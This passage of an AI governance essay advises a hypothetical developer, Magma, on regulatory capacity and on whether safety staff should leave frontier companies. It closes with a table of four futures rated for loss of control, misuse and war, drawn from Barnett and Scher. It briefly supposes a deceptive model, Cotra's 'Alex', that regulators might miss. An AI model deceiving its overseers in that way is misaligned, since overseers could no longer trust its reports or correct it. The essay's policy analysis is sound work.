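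They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. Their example is SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, which state officials could not have lowered. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, but it shows how quickly a cost threshold written into a statute can go out of date.

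Critics might say that stronger agencies will look for reasons to use their power. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, but that is less reassuring when the politicians are the ones misusing power. They acknowledge this danger, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and left broader emergency powers off their list because of it. The June export order, issued seven weeks after their essay, shows that an administration may already have enough power under existing law to act abruptly.

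Winter and Bullock's plan is weakest when time is as short as it is for Magma. If capacity takes years to build and Magma has one year, officials will face the decision with roughly the staff they have now. The plan would also delay stronger rules until the need is clear, which may be too late with a deceptive model like Cotra's Alex. A reporting duty would help with that only if officials could understand what the reports meant.

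Companies can easily follow the essay's advice, though, and it is hard to object to. Magma can support a federal reporting law, give CAISI early access to its models and pay for its own specialists to train government testers. These steps would help build a competent regulator, which Karnofsky's 2023 advice against drawing governments' attention did little to encourage.

### Whether safety-minded people should leave

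Governments and companies compete for the same few specialists, and some of those specialists think the companies are the wrong place to work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international review of AI safety evidence, urged safety-minded staff to leave. A long-standing argument for leaving is that a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to move faster, which may cancel out the benefit of its safety research.

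Karnofsky gave the fullest case for staying in the field in an interview with Wiblin in July 2025. He thinks many developers don't believe in the risk or don't care about it, and he rejects the idea that they all secretly want to slow down and race only because the others do. In his view, the unconcerned developers would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the field, progress would slow slightly, but the remaining companies would take less care.

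He also said he saw no way to reach a low level of risk "without government policy playing an important role". But he thinks companies are much easier to influence than governments, and gave farming as an example. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly to avoid bad publicity, and he estimated that they had kept perhaps half or more of their promises. A law would have done more for the hens, but campaigners would have had to fight for every line of it. He wants people to look for safety measures that would be as easy for AI companies to adopt.

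Karnofsky has an unusually large personal stake in this argument because he is married to Anthropic's president. He told Wiblin that nobody would see him as neutral no matter where he worked. He does not think that everyone concerned about AI should join a company.

The comparison with eggs works well for inexpensive measures, such as repairing flaws that government testers found and letting in outside evaluators, both of which developers have done. It is less useful for a long delay, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. Pressure from inside was not enough to keep Anthropic to its most expensive commitment, the promise to pause. The company gave up that promise seven months after the interview, partly because of its competitors.

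Events at OpenAI support the case for working inside a developer. The company's own researchers found the problems that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and people who had already left could not have found them. But specialists no longer have to be employed by a developer to see inside it, as METR's staff at Anthropic show. The EU's evaluation unit and CAISI are so small that one good researcher could make a noticeable difference. Government work has its own risks, as Collin Burns's four days at CAISI showed.

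Whether to work at an AI company should depend on the job. Bengio's advice is persuasive for someone who mainly makes models more capable and hopes to have influence later, since that person speeds up the race now for a benefit that may never come. It is much less persuasive for someone who can stop a training run or who runs the containment system, because their replacement might be less careful. The 2022 plans made a careful company look like the obvious place to work for people worried about AI. A person choosing today should consider jobs in government testing and independent evaluation at least as seriously, since these fields barely existed in 2022.

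### Advice for other futures

Companies may not keep running frontier AI. In 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States developed such a system by 2035. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports an average estimate of 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent.

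The participants thought the most likely form of government project was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14 percent. They put a single private contractor at 9 percent, a government laboratory and nationalisation at 4 percent each, and legal compulsion of a company at 3 percent. The organisers then showed them 35 earlier American innovations for comparison. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in that list but only 23 percent of past advances in AI. Most estimates rose slightly after this, but the participants finished close to where they had started. The policy experts still gave a government project a higher probability (40 percent) than the forecasters did (28 percent).

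The remaining 66 percent does not imply a minimal state role, because the forecasters counted a project as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model. They would have counted a project as private even if the president could halt the company's training run but chose not to. None of the federal reviews and orders of 2026 would have made a project government-led under this definition.

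*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible futures and rates the dangers of each. The last column below applies these scenarios to Magma.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | How the advice to Magma changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, with private companies in the lead | High | High | Medium | Budget time for reviews, and seek rules that also bind rivals |
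| A US national project | High | Low | High | Negotiate safety terms before joining |
| An international halt | Low | Low | Low | Be able to stop, and to prove it |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Let rival governments see enough to stay calm |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They want governments to first build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. They also doubt that light regulation can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Events in 2026 have so far supported this view.

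In a national project, Magma would no longer own its lead, and its promises to customers and investors would matter much less. It would have the most bargaining power before it signed, and should use it to secure a say over when training stops and to keep its safety staff, including foreign staff, in their jobs. Magma would also need to settle the limits on military use before signing, because the forecasters put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent if such a project succeeded. Two participants thought private companies might well volunteer as contractors, partly because safety-focused ones would want more say over speed and precautions.

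A halt would make a lead almost worthless, so Magma would have little reason to guard most of its safety research. It would need accurate records of its chips and training runs so that inspectors could confirm it had stopped. A company can start keeping such records now at little cost, and they would also help an auditor under light regulation.

The threat of sabotage changes even the advice on security. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage requires security good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival countries to watch each other's progress and interfere with it. If Magma completely hid its laboratory's work, a foreign government might assume the worst and attack its data centres.
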